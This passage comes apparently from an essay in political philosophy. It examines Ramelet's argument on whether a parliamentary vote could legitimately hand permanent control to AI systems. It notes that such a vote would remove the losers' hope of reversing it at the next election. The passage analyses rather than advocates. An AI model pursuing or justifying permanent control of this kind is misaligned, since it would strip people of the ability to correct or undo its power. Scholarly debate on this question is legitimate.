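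Ramelet's argument leaves elections with an important role, because representatives can decide for people who did not vote for them. If a parliament openly debated supersession and voted on it, nobody could say the question had never come up. The losing side would still need a reason to accept the result. Ramelet cites a study of several countries which found that people whose party loses tend to think less of their government but keep their faith in the system, at least while they believe they could win next time. If the vote gave AI systems permanent control, its opponents could not expect to reverse it at the next election, so they would lose one of the main reasons people have for accepting defeat.
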